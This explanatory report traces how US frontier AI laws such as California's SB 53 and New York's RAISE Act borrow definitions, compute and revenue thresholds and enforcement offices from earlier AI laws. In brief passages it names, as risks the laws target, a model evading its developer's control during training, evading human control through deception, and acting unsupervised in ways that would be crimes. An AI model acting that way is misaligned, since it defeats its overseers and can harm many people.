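# How frontier AI laws reuse definitions and legal machinery from earlier AI laws

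## Two kinds of AI law and the ways one can borrow from the other

A frontier AI law is a law aimed at catastrophic risks from the most capable AI models, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision. Its duties fall mainly on the companies that develop the models. California enacted the first such law in the United States in September 2025, New York and Illinois have followed, and part of the European Union's AI Act covers similar models. By then legislators had already written many present-harm AI laws, which address harms that AI causes today, such as discrimination in hiring or credit, deepfakes and undisclosed training data.

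California's frontier law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reuses a definition from earlier AI laws. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). A "foundation model" is an artificial intelligence model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to many distinctive tasks. An "artificial intelligence model" is a machine-based system that can infer from its input how to generate outputs. The same words define "artificial intelligence" in two earlier California laws, one on AI-generated content (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.1*) and one on training data (*Civil Code section 3110*). They cover a program that sorts job applications as well as the largest language model. SB 53's drafters applied this broad definition to "artificial intelligence model" and used the definitions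 of "foundation model" and "frontier model" to narrow it.

### One law of each kind

Colorado's AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205 of 2024, is this section's example of a present-harm law. WashU Law's *Comprehensive Schemes*, an online guide to AI regulation, describes how it was meant to work. The act covers "high-risk" systems, meaning AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about someone's job, health care, insurance, housing, finances or education. Developers, who build the systems, and deployers, who use them in their own businesses, must both take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. A landlord who screens tenants with such a system would have to assess its effects every year, tell applicants about it, and hear appeals. These duties depend on how the system is used and are meant to protect the person the decision affects.

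SB 53 addresses "catastrophic risk" rather than harm to a particular person. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only certain listed ways of contributing. Developers must publish how they manage this risk, which can arise before any customer has used the model.

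Both laws still need the same five parts: a definition of the technology, a covered party, a duty, an enforcer and a reporting channel. The right-hand column below follows the text of the law in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents.

| Working part | Colorado's AI Act (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the technology | High-risk AI system | Frontier model |
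| Covered party | Developers and deployers, with exemptions for some deployers that have fewer than 50 employees | Frontier developers, with heavier duties for large ones (over $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, affiliates included) |
| Duty | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, backed by documentation, impact assessments and notices to consumers | A published frontier AI framework (large developers) and a transparency report with each new model |
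| Enforcer | Attorney General only; up to $20,000 per violation | Attorney General only; up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| Reporting channel | Deployers report discrimination to the Attorney General within 90 days of discovery | Developers report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery |

A drafter can take one of these parts from an earlier law and write the other four from scratch, so the question of whether SB 53 borrowed from present-harm law needs a separate answer for each part. Similarities in the table also don't necessarily mean that one law borrowed from the other. Colorado's law and SB 53 both rely on the Attorney General alone for enforcement, but attorneys general enforce many statutes, and California's legislators didn't need Colorado's example to choose theirs.

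### The order of events

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in 2021, and the EU added rules for general-purpose AI models before adopting it in 2024. The act therefore contains both kinds of law. It sets duties for high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education, and further duties for the most capable models, those "with systemic risk".

US states pursued both kinds of law in 2024. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the state's AI Act in May. California's legislature passed SB 1047, the first serious attempt at a state frontier law, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, to put safety protocols in place before training began, and to undergo yearly outside audits. On 28 September 2024, Newsom signed Assembly Bill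 2885, which was meant to give various California statutes one standard definition of AI, according to the National Law Review.

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, which published its final report in June 2025. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, brought forward SB 53 to carry out the report's recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which was also inspired by SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it on 19 December 2025 on the condition, Davis Polk notes, that legislators pass agreed amendments bringing it closer to California's law. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate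 specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the December article and replaces it with a new one that uses California's wording for most of its definitions.

Illinois became the third state on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It goes further than the other two states' laws by requiring an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

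Meanwhile, Colorado legislators pushed the start of the state's 2024 act from February to 30 June 2026. A federal lawsuit followed, and the Attorney General confirmed that he would not enforce the act over the summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, so the 2024 act "will not take effect" (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The replacement covers "automated decision-making technology" instead of "high-risk" AI systems but still uses the concept of consequential decisions. It will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

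When Wiener's staff drafted SB 53, they could draw on Colorado's act and California's own present-harm laws, and also on a complete frontier AI bill that had failed the year before. So legislators did not simply address present harms first and catastrophes later.

### Three ways to reuse a law

A drafter can reuse earlier law by cross-referencing it, copying its text, or giving a new task to an existing office. The choice matters most when lawmakers amend or repeal the earlier law.

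A cross-reference gives a term the meaning it has in an existing section. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes its definition of "artificial intelligence" from the state's Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act, which concerns digital copies of people's voices and appearance. If Illinois rewrites that definition to settle a dispute about voice cloning, the change can also apply to the frontier law, even though nobody was thinking about frontier models. However, courts sometimes read a reference to one named section as fixed to that section's wording when the referring law was enacted. Repealing the voice and likeness act would raise the same doubt more sharply, since a court would have to decide whether the definition survived.

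When a law copies a definition from another law instead of referring to it, later changes to the original don't carry over. New York's law repeats California's threshold of 10^26 operations, so if California raises its figure, New York's stays the same until its legislature acts too. California could well raise it, because SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to advise every year, starting by January 2027, on whether to update the definition of a frontier model. Copies can also differ from the start. SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" differently for incident reports and in its whistleblower chapter. In the whistleblower chapter, theft of model weights (the numerical parameters that a model learns in training) counts if it leads to property damage, but for incident reports it counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The difference may be deliberate, or it may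 be left over from an earlier draft. A cross-reference would have prevented an accidental mismatch, and the whistleblower chapter does use one for "foundation model".

A legislature that gives a new task to an existing office borrows the office's staff, legal powers and working habits, but no wording. California sends incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services and Illinois turned to its emergency management agency, while New York set up an office inside its Department of Financial Services. If Illinois broke up its agency, the definition of a reportable incident would stay the same, but developers would not know where to send reports until the legislature named a successor. Slower changes, such as a budget cut or a new director with other priorities, also matter and do not appear in the statute.

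Colorado's repeal of its AI act in May 2026 is a real case to compare with these hypothetical ones. It did not change SB 53, which neither refers to Colorado's act nor relies on any Colorado office. Anything the two laws have in common comes from copying or a shared source.

### Where a frontier provision can come from

Present-harm AI laws offer frontier AI laws a definition of AI and a precedent for disclosure, though they are only one possible source. The Legislative Counsel's digest, the official summary at the head of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), begins with the training-data law and presents SB 53 as an addition to that existing regulation.

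Earlier frontier bills and executive orders are a second source, and probably the richest one for SB 53. *SB 1047*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the vetoed bill, lists whistleblower protections, enforcement by the Attorney General and a public computing cluster called CalCompute, all of which reappear in SB 53. Stanford researchers coined the term "foundation model" in 2021, and it then entered federal bills, the Biden administration's executive orders and SB 53, according to *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook on legal definitions of AI by Cavello, Garcia and colleagues (2026).

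The other kind is general law, such as employment, consumer protection, cybersecurity and public records law, which legislators wrote without AI in mind. SB 53 lets employees who want to report a danger use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. Its definition of catastrophic risk also draws on criminal law, since one of the ways it lists for such a risk to arise is a model acting unsupervised in a manner that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* discusses how general law also applies to AI directly.

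The remaining source is company practice. In SB 53's findings, the legislature noted that the major developers already published frontier AI frameworks voluntarily, but criticized the fact that not all of them report consistently. The act requires large developers to publish these frameworks. It also lets developers include the required transparency report in a system card or model card, which companies already issue with new models.

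A single provision can draw on several of these sources. SB 53's whistleblower chapter follows SB 1047 in having such protections at all, builds on California's general Labor Code, and takes its AI vocabulary from elsewhere in the act. The fact that present-harm law is older does not show that the whole chapter came from it. A cross-reference proves that one law borrowed from another, and identical wording nearly proves it. A similar structure, such as a deadline for reports to a state office, is weak evidence because legislators have used such deadlines in many fields.

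### Two claims to test

The first claim is that earlier AI laws made frontier laws easier to write, by saving staff time, reducing bargaining with companies and advocates, and lowering the risk that a court finds a new phrase too vague. There is decent evidence that reuse is common. Cavello and colleagues interviewed legislative staff and policy drafters and found "striking repetition" in definitions, even between laws with very different goals, but this doesn't measure how much effort reuse saved. The hardest part of writing SB 53 may have been political bargaining. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists what changed after the committee first approved the bill. Legislators raised the revenue line for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped independent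 audits that would have begun in 2030. A ready-made definition of AI would have done little to speed up those bargains.

The second claim is that the framings of the earlier laws lock in, meaning that an early choice persists, even where it fits badly, because later laws, firms and officials have built on it. Persistence alone doesn't prove this, since a phrase may last because it works. Supporting the claim requires cases where an inherited category suits catastrophic risk poorly and legislators kept it anyway. A likely place to find them is the habit, common in laws about present harms, of regulating AI by its use. A law built around deployers and their decisions has little to apply to when a company runs a dangerous model only internally, or when someone steals the weights. The two claims are connected, because drafters have reason to leave alone a phrase that saves them trouble. Cavello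 and colleagues observe that reused definitions carry assumptions from their old setting that later drafters can hardly see.

Colorado fits the second claim poorly. Within two years, its legislature abandoned "high-risk" AI systems, the central category of its own landmark act. But the act had never taken effect, so firms and officials had little time to build on it, and the rewrite kept the idea of a consequential decision. SB 53 gives the claim slight support. The Department of Technology's yearly review covers the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "artificial intelligence model", the definition that came from the older laws. The legislature can amend that definition at any time, but SB 53 provides no regular occasion to do so.

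## How the legal definition of AI travelled into frontier laws

SB 53 shares its broad definition of AI with California's laws on training data and AI-generated content. The definition derives from a sentence that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental forum on public policy, adopted in 2019. Drafters changed the wording at nearly every step between the OECD and California, and those changes make it possible to work out who copied from whom.

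### Four families of definitions

Cavello and colleagues group legal definitions of AI into lineages, each derived from a single original text. They write that nearly every definition in an existing or proposed law adopts or varies one of four originals.

Congress wrote the oldest of these definitions in 2018, in the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act, a law on military programs. The definition gives five alternative descriptions of AI. One covers systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, another covers systems designed to think or act like a human, and a third covers techniques such as machine learning. Mark Dalton, who wrote the handbook's entry on it, thinks the Defense Department chose a comprehensive definition over a precise one because it needed one vocabulary for planning, budgets and purchasing. Later drafters mostly adopt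 the whole definition by referring to it.

The second ancestor is the OECD's definition of "AI system", which describes what a system can do. The United States and dozens of other countries endorsed it in the hope of a common international standard. The third is the "automated decision system" of the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a federal bill from 2019. This definition covers computer processes that affect important decisions, whatever technique they use. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, the OECD updated its definition to make sure it covered chatbots, while the decision-based definition needed no change. The fourth is the EU AI Act's "general-purpose AI", which covers models that other companies can adapt to many uses.

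Statutes mix these families of definitions. The handbook classifies SB 53 under general-purpose AI, along with the EU's guidelines and the Biden administration's executive order. That classification fits the law's terms "foundation model" and "frontier model", but both terms depend on a definition of AI from the OECD family.

The editors arranged the handbook by how definitions descend from one another because of the repetition they had found in their interviews. Drafters copy definitions whole, change them slightly or combine two. Companion terms, the neighbouring definitions that narrow a broad one, may drop out unnoticed. In Colorado, for example, "consequential decision" narrowed "artificial intelligence system". The editors observed this pattern but did not count how often it occurs, though examples are easy to find. In Custis, Walker and colleagues' *OECD Recommendation of the Council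 on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of entries from the same project, Nathan Walker notes that Congress adopted a newer definition in 2020, close to the OECD's. A 2022 federal statute and a 2025 White House budget office memorandum still refer to the 2018 definition.

MultiState's *AI Policy Defined*, a survey of state bills, finds that nearly all of them now start from the OECD's definition of AI.

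### The sentence, clause by clause

The OECD revised its 2019 definition in November 2023. The table compares both versions with the state texts. Its last column covers both AB 2885, California's uniform definition of 2024, and SB 53, because they use the same sentence to define different terms. The text of SB 53 comes from GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a copy of the enacted law.

| Clause | OECD, 2019 | OECD, updated | Colorado, 2024 | SB 1047, April 2024 | AB 2885 and SB 53 |
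|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term | AI system | AI system | Artificial intelligence system | Artificial intelligence model | Artificial intelligence (AB 2885); artificial intelligence model (SB 53) |
| Kind of thing | Machine-based system | Machine-based system | Any machine-based system | Machine-based system | "Engineered or machine-based system" |
| Autonomy | Designed to operate with varying levels | Different systems vary, also in adaptiveness | No clause | Designed to operate with varying levels | "Varies in its level of autonomy" |
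| Objectives | Human-defined | Explicit or implicit | Any explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
| Operation | Can make predictions, recommendations or decisions | Infers from input how to generate outputs | Infers from inputs how to generate outputs | Infers from input how to generate outputs | Can infer from input how to generate outputs |
| Examples of outputs | The operation clause itself lists them | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | The same four | None | None |
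| Effect | Influences real or virtual environments | Can influence physical or virtual environments | Same as updated OECD | Same as updated OECD | Same as updated OECD |

The newer versions of the definition rely heavily on the verb "infers." The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2885* (2024), an analysis of the uniform-definition bill, treats inference as the feature that separates AI from ordinary computing. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, disputes this in her entry for Custis and colleagues. She argues that rule-based programs such as ELIZA, an early chatbot, don't infer in any ordinary or technical sense, so the definition misses some well-known AI. She adds that it also covers software that few people call AI, such as a traditional weather forecasting system, which turns sensor readings into forecasts that lead people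 to put on a coat. Rumman Chowdhury, writing in the same collection, reads Colorado's almost identical words as covering rule-based systems too. Courts could also disagree about whether the definition covers such systems.

California itself made smaller changes. It took the words "engineered or" from the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. The committee liked them because future AI might run on living tissue instead of silicon chips. The drafters also left out the OECD's examples of outputs, but this doesn't narrow the definition because they were only examples.

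California's autonomy clause may be a drafting error. In the OECD's updated text, AI systems differ from one another in their level of autonomy, but California's definition requires each system to be one that "varies in its level of autonomy". Read strictly, this would exclude a program with a single fixed level of autonomy. A court would probably not read it that way, because the definition should cover AI of every level of complexity, according to the committee's analysis. SB 53 nevertheless kept the wording.

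### Where SB 53 got its sentence

SB 53's wording could have come from AB 2885, which became law, or from SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's vetoed frontier bill. The record of the 2024 session shows that the wording appeared first in AB 2885.

SB 53's chain of definitions begins with a sentence from AB 2885, which Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in February 2024. At first the bill stated only that the legislature intended to write a definition. The version of 21 March, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2885* (2024), contained the first draft, without the autonomy clause. It applied only to a section of the Government Code that required a state official to report on the risks of deepfakes. By mid-April Bauer-Kahan had moved the definition to the section on the state's inventory of high-risk automated decision systems. The privacy committee, which she chaired, then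 proposed adding the autonomy clause to match international definitions. The wording did not change again, and it is now in the California Government Code's *Section 11546.45.5* (2024).

California and Colorado drew separately on the OECD's updated definition of AI. Colorado cannot have been the source for California's AB 2885, because its legislators introduced their AI bill on 10 April 2024, 20 days after AB 2885 first included a definition.

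In its April analysis, the committee also counted 63 bills and resolutions mentioning AI in the 2023–2024 session, up from 13 in 2021–2022, and warned that competing definitions would confuse regulators and companies. SB 1047 had one of the competing definitions, which combined the autonomy phrase from the OECD's 2019 text with the inference clause from the updated one and did not contain the words "engineered or".

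On 18 June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered SB 1047 and proposed amendments that replaced the bill's definition of AI with AB 2885's, word for word. The committee's chair had written that uniform definition. The bills that became California's training-data law and its law on AI-generated content made the same switch. In April, each had its own definition, and the second bill's closely followed the one Congress adopted in 2020. Both bills ended the session with AB 2885's definition.

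Newsom vetoed SB 1047 the day after he signed AB 2885, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) shows that the sentence defining AI was already in SB 53 when the committee examined the bill the following July.

Wiener's staff more likely took the sentence from their own vetoed bill, SB 1047, than directly from AB 2885. SB 53 and the June 2024 text of SB 1047 both use it to define "artificial intelligence model", while AB 2885 uses it to define "artificial intelligence". But the staff also had a reason to keep the wording, since by 2025 it was existing law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316*, an analysis of another bill that year, cites it as existing law. Either way, the words came from AB 2885, which was not written with frontier models in mind.

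The committee's April 2024 analysis had suggested that later bills could start from the common definition and add language to narrow it. SB 53's drafters did that, but they copied the definition into the bill instead of referring to it. Copying it had one practical benefit, because the Government Code section containing the definition was due to expire in 2029, as the committee had pointed out.

New York copied California's wording for most of its terms, while Illinois defines AI by referring to its own voice and likeness law. That explicit reference makes Illinois the clearest example of a frontier law taking its definition of AI from a present-harm law.

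### A "model" defined as a "system"

SB 53's drafters changed only the term being defined. The OECD wrote its sentence to define an AI *system*, and AB 2885 used it to define AI in general. SB 53 uses it to define an AI *model*, which makes a model a kind of "engineered or machine-based system", although engineers normally distinguish models from systems.

Training produces a model, which consists of the weights, which can number in the billions, and the calculation that uses them to turn an input into an output. A system is the whole product that someone uses. In a commercial chatbot, it includes several parts besides the model. Scaffolding is ordinary code that runs the model repeatedly, stores its notes and connects it to tools such as a web browser. Filters are separate programs, often small models themselves, that check requests and answers and block some of them. A router decides which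 of several models handles a request.

Mitchell makes the same distinction when she criticises the OECD's text, noting that a model is often only one part of a system such as ChatGPT, which may also contain rules and hand-designed algorithms. Christine Custis, who wrote the entry on the 2019 version, counts it as a strength that the OECD's definition doesn't use the word "model". The privacy committee also knew the difference, having explained in its analysis of AB 2885 that a model is the algorithm a machine learning tool develops during training. Two months later, the committee's amendments to SB 1047 put AB 2885's sentence under the heading "artificial intelligence model".

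SB 1047 had already mixed the words "model" and "system". Wiener introduced it in February 2024 as the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Legislature, 2024). The 16 April version, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), replaced "Systems" with "Models" in the title but still defined a model as a "machine-based system".

Other parts of SB 53 rely on the narrow, engineering sense of "model". The act defines a model weight as a numerical parameter *in* a frontier model. Deploying a model includes making it available for combination with "other software", which makes sense only if the model is itself one piece of software. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. A court reading the act as a whole would probably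 conclude that "model" means the trained component.

Still, the word "system" gives a lawyer something to argue with, and the argument would matter more for some parts of a product than for others:

- **Weights** belong to the model on any reading. The act also protects them by name, so a thief who takes only the file of weights, which can do nothing until someone runs it, has still taken something the law covers.
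- **Scaffolding** is the hardest case. Suppose a developer leaves the weights alone but adds code that lets an existing model work unattended for days with access to a company's servers. SB 53 requires a transparency report for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. If the model is the whole system, the developer has modified it, perhaps substantially. If the model is only the trained component, nothing about it has changed, although the risk may have risen a great deal.
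- **Filters** raise the same question in reverse. A developer who switches off a filter against requests about biological weapons has changed the system and left the model as it was.
- **A router** creates a puzzle about arithmetic. Suppose one product sends requests to three models trained with 6, 3 and 2 × 10^25 operations. None of them passes SB 53's threshold of 10^26 alone, but together they come to 1.1 × 10^26. The act's counting rule makes this sum hard to defend, since it adds later training to the original run of a "preceding foundation model" and so follows one model at a time.

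SB 53 eases the problem of scaffolding and filters by requiring large developers to describe in their published frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial. The public can then see each company's rule, though two companies can choose different rules for the same change.

SB 1047 had addressed the boundary. Its June 2024 text defined a "covered model derivative" to include a copy of a covered model combined with other software. It also defined "post-training modification" to include removing a model's safeguards and giving it access to tools or data. SB 53 has the sentence about AI but neither of these terms. The omission looks like the loss described in the handbook, but it may have been deliberate. SB 1047 would have required developers to guard against unsafe modifications and to be able to shut down every derivative they controlled, so it needed to define where a model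 ended. SB 53 mostly requires publication and reporting, and its drafters may have decided to accept a vaguer boundary.

### How much the borrowed sentence decides

In SB 53, the borrowed definition of AI is the broadest of three nested definitions, followed by "foundation model" and then "frontier model". Two examples show which of these definitions determine what the law covers.

The first is an email spam filter that a company trained on millions of messages. It is an engineered system with an objective, and it infers from each message a label, "spam" or "not spam", that determines which folder the message goes to. This influences a virtual environment, so the filter is an artificial intelligence model under SB 53. A foundation model must meet three further conditions, and the filter fails at least two of them. Its training data may be broad, but its designers did not aim for general output,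 since it can only give one of two answers, and nobody can adapt it to a wide range of distinct tasks. SB 53 therefore does not regulate the filter, however much computing power went into training it.

An older spam filter that only checks senders against a list of blocked addresses is harder to classify at the first step. It does not infer anything in Mitchell's sense of the word, but Chowdhury's reading would include rule-based programs. The dispute does not affect the outcome under SB 53, because the older filter also fails the conditions for a foundation model.

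The second example is a large language model behind a chatbot, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations on text from across the internet. Like the spam filter, it counts as an AI model. It also meets all three conditions for a foundation model: its training data are broad, its developers wanted general output, and people can use it for translation, programming or legal research. Because its training exceeded 10^26 operations, it is a frontier model too. A smaller chatbot trained with 10^25 operations would count as an AI model and a foundation model, but not as a frontier model.

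The spam filter and both chatbots all meet the borrowed definition of AI. That definition would change the outcome only for something that met the two inner definitions but not this outer one. It is hard to think of a case, because a program trained on broad data to produce general output will always infer outputs from inputs. The nearest candidate is the committee's example of a future AI grown from living tissue, but the words "engineered or" already cover it.

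In spring 2025, the bill defined a "developer" as someone who had trained a foundation model with at least $100 million worth of computing power, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025). By July, the threshold was 10^26 operations and was part of the definition of "large developer", and the bill did not yet define "frontier model". Legislators kept revising the terms that decided who had to comply, but they left the definition of AI unchanged between July and the final act. Reusing it spared them an argument, though probably a small one, because little depended on the definition.

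Colorado's 2024 act, since repealed, used the same kind of definition of AI but had no definition of foundation model to narrow it. Its other main terms narrowed AI by use, such as making consequential decisions. An ordinary office tool can come close to doing that, for instance when a spam filter discards a job application. Legislators therefore exempted a list of technologies, including spam filters, calculators, spreadsheets and spell-checkers. MultiState describes the list as a template for other states. Chowdhury notes that the exemptions did not apply if one of these tools made a consequential decision. SB 53 needs no such list because its three conditions for a foundation model exclude all of these tools, whatever decisions they affect.

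The same conditions reduce the confusion between models and systems. A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, and nobody trains ordinary scaffolding code. A filter or a router may be a trained model, but its output is too narrow to qualify. The main model is therefore probably the only part of a chatbot product that could count as a frontier model. The conditions do not settle whether a change to the surrounding parts counts as a change to the frontier model, so the borrowed word "system" can still affect what a developer has to do. Developers who turn an existing model into an autonomous agent will face this question first.

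## Which models and companies are covered

SB 53 defines AI broadly enough to include almost every relevant system, so the act's coverage depends on the computing power used to train a model and the revenue of the company that trained it. The thresholds for both come mainly from earlier attempts to regulate frontier AI. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 used neither measure and instead covered companies based on the decisions about people that their systems helped make.

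### How Colorado's act chose its targets

Colorado's law classed an AI system as "high-risk" based on its part in a consequential decision. According to Business Law Today's *Colorado Enacts Law Regulating High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the decision had to have a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a consumer got something such as a job or a loan, or on its cost or terms.

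In the many cases where software advises and a person chooses, coverage depended on whether the software's output was a "substantial factor" in the decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required such a factor to assist in making the decision, be capable of altering the outcome, and come from an AI system. Software that scores job applicants and passes the best ten to a manager meets all three conditions. Software that only lists the same applicants by date of application fails the second because it doesn't change who gets the job. The statute joins the conditions with "and", but Foley & Lardner's *Colorado Passes New AI Law to Protect Consumer Interactions* (2024) joined them with "or", which would make every output of an AI system a substantial factor.

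The act gave duties to both developers and deployers, and an employer that built its own screening tool was both. Apart from exemptions for some small deployers, the act applied regardless of how many consumers a company dealt with. Foley & Lardner contrasts this with the state's privacy act.

Colorado's replacement law of 2026 keeps this structure but changes the terms. It does not use the words "artificial intelligence" and has no small-business exemption, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026). It applies to technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. The National Law Review's *Colorado's New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes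 this as a higher threshold than "substantial factor".

### Why a test based on use misses catastrophic risk

Colorado's method applies only after someone has used a system to make a decision about a person. A frontier model can become dangerous before then in at least three ways.

- **During training and testing**, a model might evade its developer's control. Nobody has deployed it, and there is no consumer whose application it has affected.
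- **After a theft of the weights**, the thief might use the model to design a pathogen. The developer has supplied nothing to a customer, and the thief is not deciding anyone's loan.
- **During internal use**, a company might run its best model on its own research for months before selling it. The research involves no consequential decision, however much access the model has to the company's computers.

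Releasing a model to the public would not by itself have brought it under the 2024 act either. The act exempted tools that answer consumers' questions in natural language, as long as they had a usage policy prohibiting discriminatory or harmful content (the list of exemptions is reproduced in proposed edits to the act by BSA (2024), a software industry group). A chatbot that gave someone expert help with a nerve agent could therefore have stayed outside the act, provided that its developer had published such a policy and nobody used it for consequential decisions. The act's purpose was to prevent discrimination, so this was not an oversight.

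SB 53 has no equivalent of the deployer, so a bank or hospital that uses a frontier model has no duties under it. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts to train a frontier model and intends to use enough computing power to pass the threshold, so its status doesn't depend on having customers. The text in GovBuddy also defines catastrophic risk to include risks from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", which covers all three cases above. Some duties still apply only at release, such as the transparency report, which is due when a developer makes a new model available to a third party.

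When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he explicitly invited California's legislators to use the older method of basing coverage on how a system is used. His veto message, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 53, objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in high-risk environments, involved critical decision-making or used sensitive data. Those factors are close to the criteria in Colorado's act. He also complained that the bill would apply strict standards to the most basic functions if a large system performed them. A year later he signed SB 53, which also ignores how customers use a model. His second objection had lost much of its force by then, because SB 53's requirements are much lighter than SB 1047's.

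So the framing of present-harm law did not determine coverage here. Legislators knew of that framing and the governor pressed for something like it, but legislators kept a test based on the model and its developer.

### Where the computing threshold came from

An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, and training a large model takes an enormous number of them. Miranda Bogen, who wrote the entry on SB 53 for Cavello and colleagues, explains that lawmakers count operations because nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous abilities. Early research suggested that ability rises with training compute, the computing power spent on training, so compute became a popular but contested proxy for ability.

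The 10^26 figure goes back to President Biden's 2023 executive order, which defined a "dual-use foundation model" mainly by what it could do. According to Ranjit Singh in the same handbook, the model had to be trained on broad data, contain at least tens of billions of parameters and be useful in many contexts. It also had to perform well at tasks that seriously threatened security, or be easy to modify to do so. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with these abilities met the definition even if its developer used safety filters to try to block them.

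That definition was hard to apply from outside a company, so the federal government added a numerical threshold for reporting purposes. Singh compares the threshold to fissile material in nuclear regulation, because both help officials decide where to look. Developers had to report models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". SB 1047 and SB 53 both repeat those words, so their drafters very likely copied them.

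The federal scheme used a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide who had to report, while its definition of the model described dangerous abilities. SB 53 instead makes the threshold part of its definition of a frontier model and includes similar dangers in its definition of catastrophic risk. A harmless model above the threshold is therefore a frontier model, while a dangerous model below it is not.

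President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, eight months before SB 53 became law. California's threshold was unaffected because the drafters had copied the number instead of referring to the order.

The other half of the definition, "foundation model", comes from the Stanford researchers' 2021 paper. They meant any model trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, that people can adapt to a wide range of later tasks. In self-supervision, a model learns from raw data without human labels, for instance by predicting the next word of a text. Bogen points out that SB 53's drafters removed the detail about self-supervision and added that the model must be designed for generality of output. She thinks the debates over the EU AI Act probably influenced that change. The EU's term, "general-purpose AI model", covers models that display "significant generality" and can competently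 perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

None of these elements came from a law about present harms. The federal order addressed discrimination and privacy elsewhere in its text, but Singh notes that those harms played no part in the dual-use definition. Civil rights and labor groups criticised the order for basing its most concrete category of model on national security alone.

### The revenue test

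SB 1047 covered a model above the 10^26 threshold only if its training compute also cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began, according to a 2024 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. SB 53 uses the developer's revenue instead of the model's training cost, with a $500 million line separating large frontier developers from the rest.

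Size tests were common in technology law well before SB 53. The EU's Digital Services Act has special rules for platforms with 45 million monthly users, and Cavello and colleagues compare this cutoff to the EU's computing threshold for AI models because both single out a few major companies. Colorado's privacy act uses the number of consumers. The closest match to SB 53 is the California Consumer Privacy Act, which covers a business if, among other tests, its annual gross revenues "in the preceding calendar year" were above a set amount, originally $25 million. SB 53 uses nearly the same phrase with a threshold of $500 million.

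The similarity is weak evidence of borrowing, because there are few ways to write a revenue test. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection names SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the governor's working group as inspirations for SB 53, and mentions no privacy law. It says the revenue threshold is meant to place stricter duties on better-resourced companies. The idea of sparing small firms may come partly from earlier technology laws, but the number came from negotiations over SB 53, which raised it from $100 million in an earlier draft.

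### New York's first test and its replacement

New York's RAISE Act initially combined compute and cost thresholds, as SB 1047 had. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the version that the legislature passed in 2025 defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million, or one derived from such a model by knowledge distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and the smaller model can keep much of the larger one's ability at far lower cost.

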